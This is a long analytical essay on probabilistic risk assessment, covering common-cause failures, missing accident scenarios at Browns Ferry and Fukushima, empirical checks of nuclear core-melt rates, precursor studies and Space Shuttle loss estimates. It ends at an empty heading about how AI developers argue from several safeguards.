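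Six of the 27 programs never failed, and 23 succeeded on more than 99.9 percent of the inputs. But several programs failed on the same input far more often than independence would predict, and on some inputs eight failed. Even if every program had failed as often as its reported success rate allows, the chance of eight independent failures on at least one of a million inputs would be below one in 10 billion. Knight and Leveson rejected independence at the 99 percent confidence level, in a passage that Ganssle, who writes about embedded software, quotes on his blog.

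The programs could fail together without the programmers copying from each other. When Knight and Leveson asked the programmers which parts of the problem had been hardest, they gave surprisingly similar answers. Suppose that 1 percent of inputs are hard, that each program fails on a tenth of the hard ones, independently of the others, and that no program fails on the rest. Each program then fails once in 1,000 inputs. Two programs fail together once in 10,000 inputs, a hundred times more often than if their failures were independent across all inputs. Equipment can behave the same way, with a severe earthquake as the hard input.

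The experiment covered one problem and one specification, and most of the programmers had only a few months of work experience. Professionals might share fewer mistakes, or more if they had similar training. Supporters of N-version programming criticized the result, and Knight and Leveson responded in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that they had tested only one aspect of the method, statistical independence. They said they had concluded that anyone who uses several versions must allow for shared errors when calculating reliability, not that using several versions is useless.

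The cost of N-version programming long limited it mostly to safety-critical systems. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) reports that people have started experimenting with it again because language models now write programs cheaply. The lower cost does not address the objection that different versions may share the same mistakes.

### Two reactors on one site

Risk studies have traditionally covered one reactor at a time, even at sites with several. Interest in accidents involving more than one reactor grew after Fukushima, where several melted down. Cooper and Kuritzky (2026), in *NRC-RES' Sitewide, All Hazards Level 3 PRA Project*, report the NRC's findings for an American site with two nearly identical pressurised water reactors.

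The study's estimate of core damage frequency for one reactor is 1.25 × 10<sup>-4</sup> a year. If the reactors were independent, the probability of core damage at both in the same year would be about 1.6 × 10<sup>-8</sup>. The study's estimate for core damage at both is 1.3 × 10<sup>-5</sup>, about 800 times higher and about a tenth of the estimate for one reactor. Earthquakes account for 53 percent of this two-reactor risk, loss of the water system that carries heat away from plant equipment for 25 percent, and loss of outside power for 14 percent. Wind and fire make up most of the rest. In the strongest earthquakes, an accident that damages one core damages the other too.

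To get these results, the analysts went through the combinations of failures that damage one core and asked how likely the same failures were at the other reactor. They had almost no data on this, so they assigned standard values. If a shared cause had disabled a group of components at the first reactor, they generally gave it a 0.2 chance of disabling the matching group at the second. They used 1.0 for very large groups of components, for some operator actions, such as restoring outside power, and for most earthquake damage, which assumes that any such failure at the first reactor also happens at the second.

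Cooper and Kuritzky describe these values as conservative and say the assumption about earthquakes makes little difference to the result. The total seems fairly robust. Even if the contributions from lost water, lost power and wind were all ten times too high, correcting them would lower the total by only about 40 percent, because earthquakes would still account for most of it. The model also describes the plant as it was in 2012, without most of the portable emergency equipment added later. So the exact figure of 1.3 × 10<sup>-5</sup> deserves little weight, but a joint accident is clearly far more likely than multiplying two independent frequencies would suggest.

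### What data would settle the question

For a given pair of safeguards, the missing number is how often the second has failed when the first has. The most useful evidence for this is the condition of the second safeguard each time somebody finds the first one broken. For larger groups, Rausand divides the number of events in which a given number of safeguards failed by the number of times that many were called on together. Plants often record failures more carefully than the times safeguards were called on, and the rate can't be calculated without both.

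Estimating β, the share of failures that come from shared causes, takes many demands. Suppose each safeguard in a pair fails once in 1,000 demands. In 100,000 demands on the pair, we would expect about five joint failures from shared causes if β is 0.05 and one if β is 0.01. If workers tested a single pair every month, they would need more than 8,000 years to reach that many demands. With a thousand similar pairs they would need about eight, which is feasible, but only if the pairs really are similar. An average over a thousand pairs of breakers would have been a poor guide to the danger at Salem, which came from how that plant maintained its own breakers.

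Inspections can find shared causes of failure sooner than statistics can. Two breakers with stiff latches may both pass a test, and if the record shows only "passed", its readers won't learn that both are worn. Failures from one cause can also happen at different times. Rausand describes gas detectors in a damp room that fail because of the humidity, possibly a long time apart, so investigators have to compare failures over months.

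Comparing plants would help show where the dependence comes from. If one crew maintains both breakers at some plants and two crews split the work at others, and the plants are otherwise alike, the difference in joint failures would indicate how much using a single crew matters. The current records make this comparison hard because they allow only one cause per event. Wishart and colleagues suggest recording several weighted causes, but analysts would then have to reassess every failure in the database.

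Software is easier to test because a computer can run many inputs without waiting for real emergencies. A million inputs were enough for Knight and Leveson to reject independence among programs that failed up to once in a hundred inputs. Confirming independence in very reliable programs is much harder. To be 95 percent confident that a pair fails together less than once in a million demands, an engineer needs about three million demands in a row without a joint failure. Showing a rate ten times lower takes ten times as many. *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* (Butler and Finelli) concludes that experiments cannot justify assuming independence at the reliability that life-critical systems need, and that the other arguments for independence are too weak to rely on.

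The tests must also resemble the emergency. Monthly tests in normal conditions measure only how often two pumps fail together in those conditions. To learn what an earthquake would do to both, engineers need evidence from real earthquakes or from equipment shaken in tests.

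## Whether the scenarios cover what can happen

The total in a PRA is the sum of its scenarios' frequencies. Frequencies can't be negative, so leaving out a scenario can only make the total too low. Suppose a study correctly estimates that each of its ten accidents happens once in a million years, for a total of 1 in 100,000 per year. If the analysts missed an eleventh that happens once in 20,000 years, the true total is 6 in 100,000 per year. Better data on the ten would not reveal the mistake. Overestimates elsewhere may happen to cancel it, but analysts can't count on that.

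Stipulating failures can also leave scenarios out. An analyst who assumes that both pumps fail can work out what follows, but the calculation will not show that a third pump on the same cable could fail too, because it contains only the failures the analyst put there. WASH-740, the Brookhaven study, partly avoided this problem by assuming that half the fission products escaped, without specifying how. Its estimate of up to 3,400 deaths therefore covers any route to that release, including routes nobody had imagined. However, the group could not derive a probability from the causes this way.

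### A car that won't start

People who read a fault tree may not notice that part of it is missing. *Fault Trees* (Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein, 1978) tested this with a diagram of the reasons a car fails to start. The full diagram had branches for the battery, the starting system, the fuel system, the ignition system, the engine and mischief, plus one for "all other problems". College students imagined 100 trips delayed by a starting failure and estimated how many delays came from each branch.

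One group of 93 students saw the full diagram, and two smaller groups saw diagrams with three branches removed. Everyone read in the instructions that the branches shown probably did not cover every possibility.

Students with the full diagram attributed 19.5 percent of failures to the starting system, 14.4 percent to ignition, 5.1 percent to mischief and 7.8 percent to all other problems. Students who never saw the first three branches should therefore have put about 46.8 percent under "all other problems". They put 14 percent there. Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein (1980), in *Facts vs. Fears*, give the results for each group, including professional mechanics who took the same test:

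| Group | Branches removed | "Other" on the full diagram | What "other" should have become | What they answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 29 students | Starting, ignition, mischief | 7.8% | 46.8% | 14.0% |
| 26 students | Battery, fuel, engine | 7.8% | 61.1% | 22.7% |
| 16 mechanics | Starting, ignition, mischief | 6.0% | 44.1% | 21.5% |

People assigned the rest to the branches they could see. Among students who saw the first shortened diagram, for example, the battery's share rose from 26 to 43 percent. In a second experiment, people with a shortened diagram also judged starting failures less likely overall. That result matters more for risk studies, where an omission lowers the estimated total risk as well as distorting the shares.

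Slovic and colleagues call the mechanics, who averaged about 15 years of experience, almost as insensitive to the omissions as the students. That seems a little harsh, since the mechanics moved about 41 percent of the missing share to "all other problems", compared with 16 percent for students with the same diagram. But the mechanics still overlooked more than half of what was missing, and with so few of them, the difference could be partly chance.

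People may do this because unlisted causes don't come to mind (availability), because they file a missing cause under a remaining branch (ambiguity), or because they trust whoever drew the diagram (credibility). Russo and Kolzow (1994) tested these three explanations in *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees*. Which one is right matters for a risk study, because a reviewer who files a bad starter motor under "battery" has at least counted it, while one who trusts the analysts may not have thought of it at all.

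The task in the experiment was more like reading a risk study than writing one, since analysts draw their own trees and search for causes systematically. But analysts can also leave too little room for surprises. Slovic and colleagues describe a test in which seven internationally known geotechnical engineers predicted how high an embankment could rise before its clay foundation failed. Each gave a range meant to have an even chance of containing the true height, and all seven ranges missed it. If their errors had been independent, that would happen once in 128 such tests. More likely, the errors were linked because the engineers used similar methods and missed the same thing.

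### The fire at Browns Ferry

On 22 March 1975, a fire broke out at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama, in the cable room below the control room that Units 1 and 2 shared. It disabled all the emergency core cooling systems at Unit 1 and most of those at Unit 2, according to Lochbaum (2016), in *Nuclear Plant Accidents*. Unit 1 had five such systems, but the builders had not kept the systems' cables apart. Bartel counts more than 1,600 affected cables, 628 of them important to safety. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Fire When Not Ready* puts the lowest water level at about 18 inches above the core, down from the normal 15 feet. Workers then got water into the reactor with pumps that were not part of the safety systems.

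A fault tree can easily miss an accident like this. It shows what each pump needs, such as power and a control signal, but not necessarily which rooms the cables run through. Five cooling systems can look separate in the tree even though their cables all run through one room.

Before the fire, AEC inspectors and managers had recorded their concern that the cable installations fell short of the plant's safety analysis and of good industry practice, but nobody had expressed that concern as a probability. According to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, fire rules at the time relied heavily on requirements for large non-nuclear industrial buildings. The Reactor Safety Study was still a draft, and Bartel describes its scope as internal events at full power, which broadly means accidents that start with the plant's own equipment or operators while the reactor is running normally.

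The Browns Ferry fire was therefore a known danger that the main study did not cover. The final report, published seven months after the fire, added an estimate of how likely such a fire was to damage the core. It treated the contribution to risk as very small, which Lewis and colleagues did not accept. A sceptic would say that the event was first left out and then included at too low a probability.

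Seven years after the fire at Browns Ferry, Mays, Poloski and colleagues (1982) published the next study of the plant, a PRA of Unit 1, as part of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Interim Reliability Evaluation Program*. They excluded fires, floods, earthquakes and sabotage. Analysts can have good reasons for such a limit, and this program was partly meant to train people in the method. But the result is not the plant's total risk, because it omits fires, the type of accident for which the plant is best known.

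The scenarios that a study leaves out can account for much of the risk. In applications that the owners of 20 American reactors filed between 2008 and 2013, fire accounted on average for about 70 percent of the estimated core damage frequency. At a plant with that average share, a study that left out fires would give less than a third of the total. The fire estimates may be wrong too, since it is hard to model how a fire spreads through a plant, but including them at least lets readers dispute them.

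When plant studies assume that the reactor vessel cannot break, they also leave out embrittlement, the slow loss of toughness in the vessel's metal. The Union of Concerned Scientists (2019) points out that embrittlement forced the Yankee Rowe plant to shut down.

### The flood at Fukushima

Fukushima Daiichi initially coped with the magnitude 9.0 earthquake of March 2011. Bartel writes that the plant followed its emergency procedures and had emergency power to cool the cores. The tsunami then disabled that power along with other vital systems, and three reactors melted down.

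Fukushima best fits "known but excluded". The plant's designers had allowed for a tsunami, but a lower one than the one that struck, and according to Bartel, an NRC study of five American plants had analysed events of this kind in 1990.

The often-quoted figure of one severe accident in 100,000 reactor-years is harder to classify, because a reader can't tell from the number alone whether it includes large tsunamis. If it left them out, it was never an estimate of the total risk. If it included them, it probably underestimated how likely they were, though a single accident could also have been bad luck.

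Slovic and colleagues quote Robert Kates, who studied people living on flood plains in the early 1960s. He found that recent floods seemed to set an upper limit on the losses managers thought they should worry about. Something similar may have happened in Japan, although reactor designers can draw on more than recent memory.

Rasmussen's team had already identified the loss of all alternating current as an important route to core damage, and the tsunami caused such a loss. But a study that lists a sequence can still underestimate its frequency if it leaves out one of the causes. Take a hypothetical coastal plant that loses outside power once in ten years and whose generators then fail one time in a thousand. It loses all power this way once in 10,000 years. If a wave also floods the whole plant and cuts all power once in a thousand years, the total frequency is eleven times as high.

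### Leaving room for a mistake

Nobody can put a frequency on an accident they haven't thought of, but they can allow for the chance that their study is wrong. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that a risk study gives the probability of a catastrophe only on the condition that its argument is sound. If *X* is the catastrophe and *A* means that the argument is sound, the full probability is

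P(*X*) = P(*X* given *A*) × P(*A*) + P(*X* given not *A*) × P(not *A*)

The last product does the job of the "all other problems" branch. Suppose a study gives a probability of one in a million, there is a 1 percent chance that the study is seriously flawed, and the probability is one in a thousand if it is:

(10<sup>-6</sup> × 0.99) + (10<sup>-3</sup> × 0.01) ≈ 1.1 × 10<sup>-5</sup>

The total is eleven times the study's own figure, and about nine-tenths of it comes from the chance of a flaw. If engineers add safeguards until the study's figure falls to one in a billion, the total falls only slightly, to about one in 100,000, unless the added safeguards also make a flaw less likely or less dangerous.

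The correction is much smaller when a study's figure is high to begin with. The Reactor Safety Study put the probability of a core melt at 1 in 20,000 per reactor-year. Assuming the same 1 percent chance of a flaw, and the same one-in-a-thousand probability of a melt if there is one, raises that figure by only about a fifth. The study's more reassuring figure, one in a billion for its worst accident, is far more sensitive to hidden mistakes. Even if a flaw would raise that probability only to one in a million, a 1 percent chance of a flaw multiplies the estimate by eleven.

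Ord and colleagues sort the possible mistakes into errors of theory, of modelling and of calculation. A missing scenario is an error of modelling. Their example is the Castle Bravo nuclear test of 1954, which released 15 megatons when its designers expected between 4 and 8. The designers understood the physics, but their model left out the contribution of lithium-7, which supplied most of the energy.

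One way to estimate the chance of a flaw in a risk assessment is to look at how often careful people make mistakes in other fields. One analysis estimated that journals would retract between 0.1 and 1 percent of biomedical papers if all of them received the scrutiny that papers in the top journals do. Hospital staff get about 1 to 2 percent of drug doses wrong. Neither group was doing risk assessment, so a figure like 1 percent is a reasonable guess but not much more than a guess.

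The probability of a catastrophe *if* the study is flawed is harder to estimate. Before a particle collider opened at Brookhaven, physicists calculated that the chance of it producing a dangerous form of matter was below 2 in a billion per year. Ord and colleagues count about 30 steps in the argument, so even a 1 in 10,000 chance of error at each step would give a 0.3 percent chance of a flaw somewhere. The argument was in fact flawed, because it relied on the Earth having survived similar natural collisions, and nobody would be here to notice if it had not. Tegmark and Bostrom pointed this out after the collider had been running for five years, but their corrected estimate of the risk was below one in a trillion per year, lower than the original. A flawed argument can still have a true conclusion, so the formula gives a high total only if the danger is often real when the argument is flawed.

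Ord and colleagues accept that, in general, a flaw could just as well mean that the risk is lower than the study claims. But they argue that when an estimate is already extremely low, almost any other value is higher. They also apply the formula to their own paper. If a study gives one in a billion and their method revises it to one in a million, the result is still about one in 10 million even with a 90 percent chance that their method is wrong.

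A second argument helps if it doesn't share the weaknesses of the first. Ord and colleagues praise a 2008 analysis of black holes at the Large Hadron Collider for this reason. In it, Giddings and Mangano argued that any black holes would decay, that if some were stable they would probably keep their electric charge, and that if some were both stable and neutral they would either take longer than the Earth's lifetime to consume the planet or would already have destroyed stars that astronomers can see.

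The analysis gave no probability, but Michelangelo Mangano mentioned probabilities below 10<sup>-40</sup> at a conference, according to *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017). Even if each of the three arguments had only a 1 in 10,000 chance of being wrong, and those chances were independent, the probability that all three were wrong would be one in a trillion. To reach 10<sup>-40</sup>, one would also have to be almost certain that nothing bad would happen even if all three were wrong.

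### Accidents that nobody can foresee

The sociologist Charles Perrow argued in *Normal Accidents* (1984), a book prompted by the Three Mile Island accident, that some accidents will always be missing from any list of scenarios. In a complex system, small failures can combine in ways that nobody expects. If the system is also tightly coupled, they spread before anyone can work out what is happening. Perrow thought such systems would eventually have a serious accident however well people ran them, and that society should consider abandoning some of them. Extra safeguards may not help, since they also make the system more complex.

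The number of possible combinations partly supports his argument. A plant with 1,000 components has about 166 million combinations of three failures. Most have no effect, and analysts can group many of the rest, but no one can examine each one. Slovic and colleagues mention a case that fits his argument well. The designers of the DC-10 airliner had not realised that a loss of pressure in the cargo compartment would destroy vital control systems.

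The best reply to Perrow's argument is that Robert Budnitz, looking back after forty years, judged that the Reactor Safety Study had missed no important accident sequence. He attributed the team's errors to too little data or too few experiments, not to a failure to imagine what could happen. If unforeseeable combinations of failures were as common as Perrow's argument suggests, four decades of reactor operation should have produced one that the team had overlooked.

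Much of this disagreement is about what counts as a sequence. Budnitz can classify Fukushima as a loss of all power, while Perrow's supporters can reply that the trees for Surry and Peach Bottom did not include a wave that floods several reactors. Later studies also had to add earthquakes, floods and accidents during shutdown, so Budnitz's claim is much stronger for internal events than for everything that can happen to a plant.

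Browns Ferry and Fukushima support the criticism that analysts and designers leave out dangers they know about because those dangers are hard to model or seem too unlikely. Inspectors had written about the cables at Browns Ferry, and the designers at Fukushima knew that tsunamis happen. Better procedures could correct much of this problem. The criticism is narrower than Perrow's strongest claim, for which neither accident is good evidence.

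To decide between Perrow and Budnitz, someone would have to fix the level of detail before looking at the accidents. They could take a finished study, wait for later events, and check whether its trees contained both the sequence and the cause. Meltdowns are too rare for this, but precursors are more common. These are events in which some of the failures needed for a severe accident occurred. The NRC published a study of precursors in June 1982. That November, a contractor that had done much of the work set up a group to review the study independently because of the concern its results had raised.

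Precursors would support Budnitz if the serious ones nearly always matched a scenario already in the trees, including its cause. They would support Perrow if combinations that no analyst had listed kept occurring at a steady rate, even after decades of experience and in studies that covered fires and floods. Trivial surprises should count for little, because a study can miss many of them and still get the total risk about right.

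Two teams could also estimate how many important scenarios they both missed. Suppose they study the same plant separately. One lists 40 important scenarios, the other lists 50, and 25 appear on both lists. The second team found 25 of the first team's 40, or five-eighths. If its 50 scenarios are also five-eighths of all the important ones, there are 80 in total, and 15 are on neither list. This works only if the teams' oversights are independent. Engineers with the same training will tend to miss the same accidents, and the estimate of what is missing will then be too low.

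## Whether the estimates can be checked against experience

Arguments about dependence and missing scenarios would matter less if people could check the estimates by counting reactor accidents. At the accident rates that risk studies report, this would take a very long time.

If accidents happen at random, at a steady rate of λ per reactor-year, the chance of getting through *n* reactor-years without one is e<sup>−λ*n*</sup>, which falls to 5 percent when λ*n* is about 3. An accident-free record of *n* reactor-years therefore rules out, with 95 percent confidence, any rate above about 3/*n*. Showing that core damage happens less than once in a million reactor-years would take three million reactor-years without an accident. The 417 power reactors operating in July 2026, according to the International Atomic Energy Agency's table *Age Distribution*, would need about 7,200 years to accumulate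 that many.

The world's power reactors have run for over 20,000 reactor-years, according to the World Nuclear Association's *Safety of Nuclear Power Reactors*. Even 20,000 reactor-years without a core melt would rule out only rates above about 1 in 6,700 per reactor-year. Confirming the Reactor Safety Study's estimate of 1 in 20,000 would take 60,000 reactor-years without a core melt.

Experience can refute a low estimate much sooner. If the average rate had been one in a million, there would have been a 2 percent chance of even one core melt in all that time, but there have been several.

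### Counting core melts

The number of core melts depends on which reactors are counted. Escobar Rangel and Lévêque (2012), in *How did Fukushima-Daiichi core meltdown change the probability of nuclear accidents?*, used a list of ten since 1959, half of them before 1970 and some in experimental reactors. Rose and Sweeting (2018), in *Severe Nuclear Accidents and Learning Effects*, left out experimental and military reactors, which leaves four core melts: one at a Scottish reactor in 1967 and those at Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima. *Exploring the limits of safety analysis in complex technological systems* (2012) leaves out the Scottish one too.

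All three counts stop around 2011, after roughly 15,000 reactor-years. The table gives the rate for each, worked out both ways for Fukushima, where three reactors melted:

| Source | Fukushima as one accident | Fukushima as three |
|---|---|---|
| *Exploring the limits* | 3 melts, 1 in 5,000 | 5 melts, 1 in 3,000 |
| Rose and Sweeting | 4 melts, 1 in 3,700 | 6 melts, 1 in 2,500 |
| Escobar Rangel and Lévêque | 10 melts, 1 in 1,450 | 12 melts, 1 in 1,200 |

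The choice of reactors changes the rate more than the treatment of Fukushima does. Rose and Sweeting count Fukushima once because one tsunami caused all three melts, which makes sense for estimating how often the world will have a nuclear accident. But a core damage frequency is a rate per reactor, and the cores of three reactors melted, so three seems the better count for a comparison with risk studies. Because the three melts shared a cause, they are hardly better evidence about the rate than one melt would be, and a formula that treats them as independent will give too narrow an uncertainty range.

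From the four accidents they count, Rose and Sweeting calculate a 95 percent interval of 1 in 1,442 to 1 in 13,548. The Reactor Safety Study's figure of 1 in 20,000 is outside that interval. At that rate, the chance of four or more core melts would have been less than 1 percent.

However, Rasmussen's team was writing about American reactors. By the end of 2011, those had run for 3,731 reactor-years and had one core melt by Rose and Sweeting's rules, at Three Mile Island. At a rate of 1 in 20,000 per reactor-year, the chance of at least one melt in that time was about 17 percent. The American record is therefore compatible with the figure, although the worldwide record is strong evidence against applying it to every power reactor ever built.

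### Four rates from one record

Soon after Fukushima, a French engineer and an economist wrote in a newspaper that the risk of a nuclear accident within thirty years was near 50 percent in France and over 100 percent in Europe. They had divided the number of destroyed reactors, four, by 14,000 reactor-years, then multiplied the result by the number of reactors and by thirty years. As Escobar Rangel and Lévêque point out, a probability cannot exceed 1. The two had calculated the expected number of accidents, which was 0.49 for France and 1.22 for Europe. If accidents are independent, the chance of at least one is about 39 percent in France and 70 percent in Europe.

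Escobar Rangel and Lévêque then fitted four models to their own list of ten melts. The first two assume a steady rate, but the second starts from a 1990 American risk assessment, which they treat as if it were a record of one melt in 10,000 reactor-years. The third lets the rate decline, and the best fit is a fall of about 11 percent a year. The fourth, which they prefer, gives recent years more weight, so data from ten years ago count about an eighth as much as data from this year.

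The world has since added more than 5,000 reactor-years, and nobody has reported a core melt at a power reactor in that time. That allows a rough test of the four rates. The last two columns show what each would imply if it had stayed fixed after 2011:

| Model | Melts per 10,000 reactor-years, 2010 | The same, 2011 | Expected in the next 5,000 | Chance of none |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady rate | 6.2 | 6.7 | 3.3 | 4% |
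| Steady rate, starting from a risk assessment | 4.1 | 4.4 | 2.2 | 11% |
| Declining rate | 0.10 | 0.32 | 0.16 | 85% |
| Recent years count more | 0.44 | 19.5 | 9.8 | 0.006% |

One accident raised the steady-rate estimate by 8 percent and the preferred model's estimate 44-fold, though the paper's abstract gives the second increase as a factor of ten. The preferred model forecasts only the next year, and its estimate drops by about a fifth with each year without an accident, so it is unfair to judge the model by the 0.006 percent figure. Still, its rate for 2011 implied between 0.5 and 1 core melts a year worldwide, which now looks much too high.

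The years without a melt are also some evidence that reactors have become safer, but they do not show by how much. At a rate of 1 melt in 10,000 reactor-years, the chance of no melts in 5,000 reactor-years is about 61 percent. At 1 in 50,000, an industry estimate for American plants from 2008, it is about 90 percent. This evidence can therefore barely distinguish between the two rates, although one is five times the other.

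### Using smaller accidents

Core melts are so rare that some statisticians also use smaller accidents. In *Of Disasters and Dragon Kings*, Wheatley, Sovacool and Sornette (2015) collected 174 accidents at nuclear facilities from 1946 to 2014 that killed someone or caused at least $50,000 of damage. They assigned each accident a cost, counting each death as $6 million, and worked mainly with those that cost over $20 million.

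They estimated separately how often such accidents happen and how much they cost. The frequency had fallen since the 1970s and levelled off after Chernobyl at two or three a year per thousand reactors. After Three Mile Island, the typical accident became cheaper, but the largest ones became more extreme. On the curve fitted to accidents since 1980, an accident that costs ten times as much is only about 3.5 times rarer. Fukushima accounts for nearly 60 percent of the total cost of the 174 accidents.

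With 388 reactors and the higher frequency, the model gives about 1.2 accidents a year above $20 million. Wheatley and colleagues used an even more extreme curve for the biggest losses and got a 1.3 percent chance each year of losses as large as Fukushima's, which gives even odds of such an accident within about 50 years. With the lower frequency and the simpler curve, the same calculation gives about 130 years. Wheatley and colleagues call the uncertainty "tremendous". *Reassessing the safety of nuclear power*, which uses 216 events, puts the time at between 60 and 150 years.

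Smaller accidents help to estimate how often something goes wrong, but the estimate for an accident as severe as Fukushima depends on extending a curve into a range with only two or three data points. Agreement between studies is also weak evidence that the estimates are right. Ha-Duong and Journé (2014), in *Calculating nuclear accident probabilities from empirical frequencies*, found a 14 percent chance of an accident of the highest international severity level in five randomly chosen years, or about one every 33 years. Wheatley and colleagues estimated one accident as costly as Chernobyl every 40 years. The two results are close, but both depend heavily on Chernobyl and Fukushima.

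### Whether old reactors are evidence about present ones

Defenders respond to all these counts by saying that today's reactors differ from the ones that melted. Wheatley and colleagues summarise a presentation by Jukka Laaksonen, an executive at the Russian company Rusatom Overseas, on what the industry learned from each accident. After an experimental reactor in Idaho went out of control in the 1950s, designers had to ensure that a rise in power would tend to slow the chain reaction. The 1957 accident at Windscale in England led to the principle of having several barriers against a radioactive release. After the Three Mile Island accident, the industry introduced control-room simulators and a risk model for each plant.

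The objection is partly valid, particularly against the list of ten. Rose and Sweeting also found signs of learning in a larger set of accidents and incidents, whose rate fell from 0.01 per reactor-year in 1963 to 0.004 in 2010. But the rate fell only by a factor of 2.5, and it would have to fall by a factor of 34 to go from one melt in 1,450 reactor-years to one in 50,000. If Wheatley and colleagues are right about the costs, fewer small accidents also may not mean proportionally fewer large ones.

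The objection applies less well to Fukushima. Judging by the ages in the IAEA table, about four in five of the reactors operating in July 2026 were already running in mid-2011. Their owners have added equipment since then, but the designs and sites are mostly the same. In a University of Sussex news article, Wheatley said that the reforms after earlier accidents had helped but had not sufficiently removed the possibility of an extreme disaster.

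Specialists in risk assessment object that it is unfair to compare most studies' estimates with the record of all accidents, because most studies cover only normal operation or accidents that begin inside the plant. If so, the studies' totals, like any that leave out fires or tsunamis, are not estimates of how often cores melt overall.

### Accidents that stopped short

There are more data on precursors than on core melts. Analysts take an actual event, model the plant with the same safeguards failed, and calculate the chance that the remaining ones would also have failed.

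When the breakers stuck at Salem in 1983, core damage would have required the operators to fail to shut the reactor down by hand, to which the NRC analysis gives a probability of 0.1. It would also have required a failure of the emergency supply of neutron-absorbing boron (0.010), of pressure relief (0.0088) or of auxiliary feedwater (0.0043).

1 × 0.1 × (0.010 + 0.0088 + 0.0043) ≈ 0.0023

The breakers stuck twice, so the total for Salem is 0.0046. If analysts add up such figures for every precursor in a period and divide by the reactor-years, they get a core damage frequency without waiting for a core melt.

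Only the 1 in that calculation comes from what happened at Salem, and the other numbers come from the model. The operators shut the reactor down by hand both times, but the analysts kept the standard value of 0.1 for the chance that they would fail, and two successes are too few to show that this value was wrong. A value of 0.01 would make the result ten times smaller. The analysts also used the same model as for higher power, though the reactor was at 20 percent or less and may have needed less cooling water and fewer relief valves.

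The first large American study of this kind, by Minarick and Kukielka in 1982, covered events from 1969 to 1979 and estimated roughly 2 to 5 cases of severe core damage per thousand reactor-years. That is at least thirty times the Reactor Safety Study's figure. The industry's Institute of Nuclear Power Operations objected that the estimate was far too high because the study had underestimated the chance that equipment and operators could still have prevented damage. The period also included the Three Mile Island accident, and one real accident in a few hundred reactor-years is enough to give a rate of about that size.

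The NRC has continued the programme. In its reports up to the early 2020s, the last event with a conditional probability of one in a thousand or more was the badly corroded reactor lid discovered at Davis-Besse in Ohio in 2002. A trend like this is better evidence than the figure for any one event, because a constant error in the model will not create a decline.

Apostolakis and Mosleh (1979) combined evidence from near misses with the Reactor Safety Study's estimates. They treated the study as one expert's opinion and separately modelled how far to believe that expert, taking the views of the study's critics into account.

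### Checking the parts

The failure rates used in a study are the easiest part to test. Idaho National Laboratory's *Reactor Operational Experience Results and Databases* describes how American analysts re-estimate them from operating experience. They update the frequency of initiating events every year, the reliability of components every two years, and the common-cause failure figures every four or five years.

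An early check came after Congressman Udall wrote in July 1979 to ask whether components were failing as often as the Reactor Safety Study had predicted. In the NRC transcript *Meeting of the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards* (1980), a staff member named Vesely said the study's central values had held up reasonably well, but its error bands were too narrow. For active components such as pumps, the staff planned to widen them from a factor of 3 either way to about 10. Perhaps a fifth of the plants had average failure rates ten times higher than the rest. Vesely thought the estimated frequency of core melts might rise about threefold, and said the data were not good enough for "any absolute risk evaluations".

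Vesely's staff had also asked some 30 companies which failure rates they used, and the answers for the same kind of component differed about tenfold. Some of the scatter in such data comes from how the rates are averaged. Suppose one plant has one failure in 10 hours of operation and another has one in 1,000 hours. The average of the two rates is about 0.05 per hour, but combining the plants' data gives two failures in 1,010 hours, or about 0.002 per hour, which is about 25 times lower.

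Analysts would still disagree if they used the same data. The teams in the gas-release exercises all did so, yet their estimates commonly differed more than a thousandfold. The choice of model can evidently matter far more than a tenfold disagreement about pumps, and the different rankings at Wolf Creek and Callaway may be a milder example of this effect.

Anyone with a computer can check the arithmetic. A common shortcut adds up the probabilities of the routes to failure, which works well when those probabilities are small. In a violent earthquake, two independent routes might each have a probability of 0.6, and the shortcut gives 1.2 when the right answer is 0.84. *Limitations of traditional tools for beyond design basis external hazard PRA* concludes that the usual simplifications are valid for accidents within the design basis but may greatly overstate the risk beyond it.

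Analysts can also replace part of the model with records of real emergencies. In *Risk-Informing Nuclear Reactor Safety*, Duffey and Zio (2024) did this for long losses of power, using severe events at nuclear and non-nuclear systems. Their estimated probability of core damage is 2 to 200 times that in recent licensing studies. They call it an order-of-magnitude estimate, and its accuracy depends on how well blackouts elsewhere represent blackouts at a reactor.

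The hardest things to test are how safeguards behave together in conditions that have almost never occurred, and how much risk comes from accidents that nobody has listed. To address the second, Ott and Marchaterre (1981) used American accidents that involved a design error to estimate the combined frequency of accident types not yet known. Such an estimate can show roughly how large the unlisted risk is, if new kinds of accident keep appearing as they have in the past, but it can't show which safeguard to fix.

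### The Space Shuttle

The Space Shuttle flew often enough, and was dangerous enough, for its record to test an estimate of total risk. Richard Feynman, a physicist on the commission that investigated the 1986 breakup of *Challenger*, found that NASA's managers put the chance of losing a Shuttle at about 1 in 100,000 per flight. Working engineers told him it was closer to 1 in 100.

The Shuttle made 135 flights, and two ended in the loss of the vehicle and crew. The chance of two or more losses would have been about one in a million if the risk per flight were 1 in 100,000, and 39 percent if it were 1 in 100. The engineers already knew about *Challenger* when they spoke to Feynman, so the 110 flights that followed it are a fairer test of their 1 in 100 estimate. That rate predicts an average of 1.1 losses over those flights, and there was one, *Columbia* in 2003.

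*Probabilistic Risk Assessment (PRA)*, a 2017 presentation by Boyer, the head of risk analysis at NASA's Johnson Space Center, also gives a mission risk of about 1 in 100. This agrees with the record, but the analysts knew about both losses and so had a good idea of what the answer should be. The record is also not very precise, since two losses in 135 flights are compatible with any steady rate between about 1 in 560 and 1 in 19.

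The rate probably was not steady. NASA analysts later took their model of the Shuttle as it was at the end of the programme, removed the improvements made over the years, and put the risk of loss on each of the first flights at about one in ten. If the risk had stayed that high through the 25th flight, which was *Challenger*'s last, the chance of losing no more than one Shuttle by then would have been 27 percent. So the record is consistent with the estimate but hardly confirms it.

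Boyer explains that even with this much experience, NASA had enough of its own data to estimate common-cause failures for only a few items, such as the small steering thrusters. It took the other figures from a general source, an NRC report on common-cause failures. He also warns that models of this kind are usually poor at finding "unknown or underappreciated" risks, which often come from interactions that the designers never intended.

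The two losses had different causes, a leaking seal in a booster rocket and a piece of foam that struck a wing. The flights were enough to show that the managers' total was wrong, but one loss from each cause is very little evidence of whether analysts had ranked the causes correctly.

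## How AI developers argue from several safeguards

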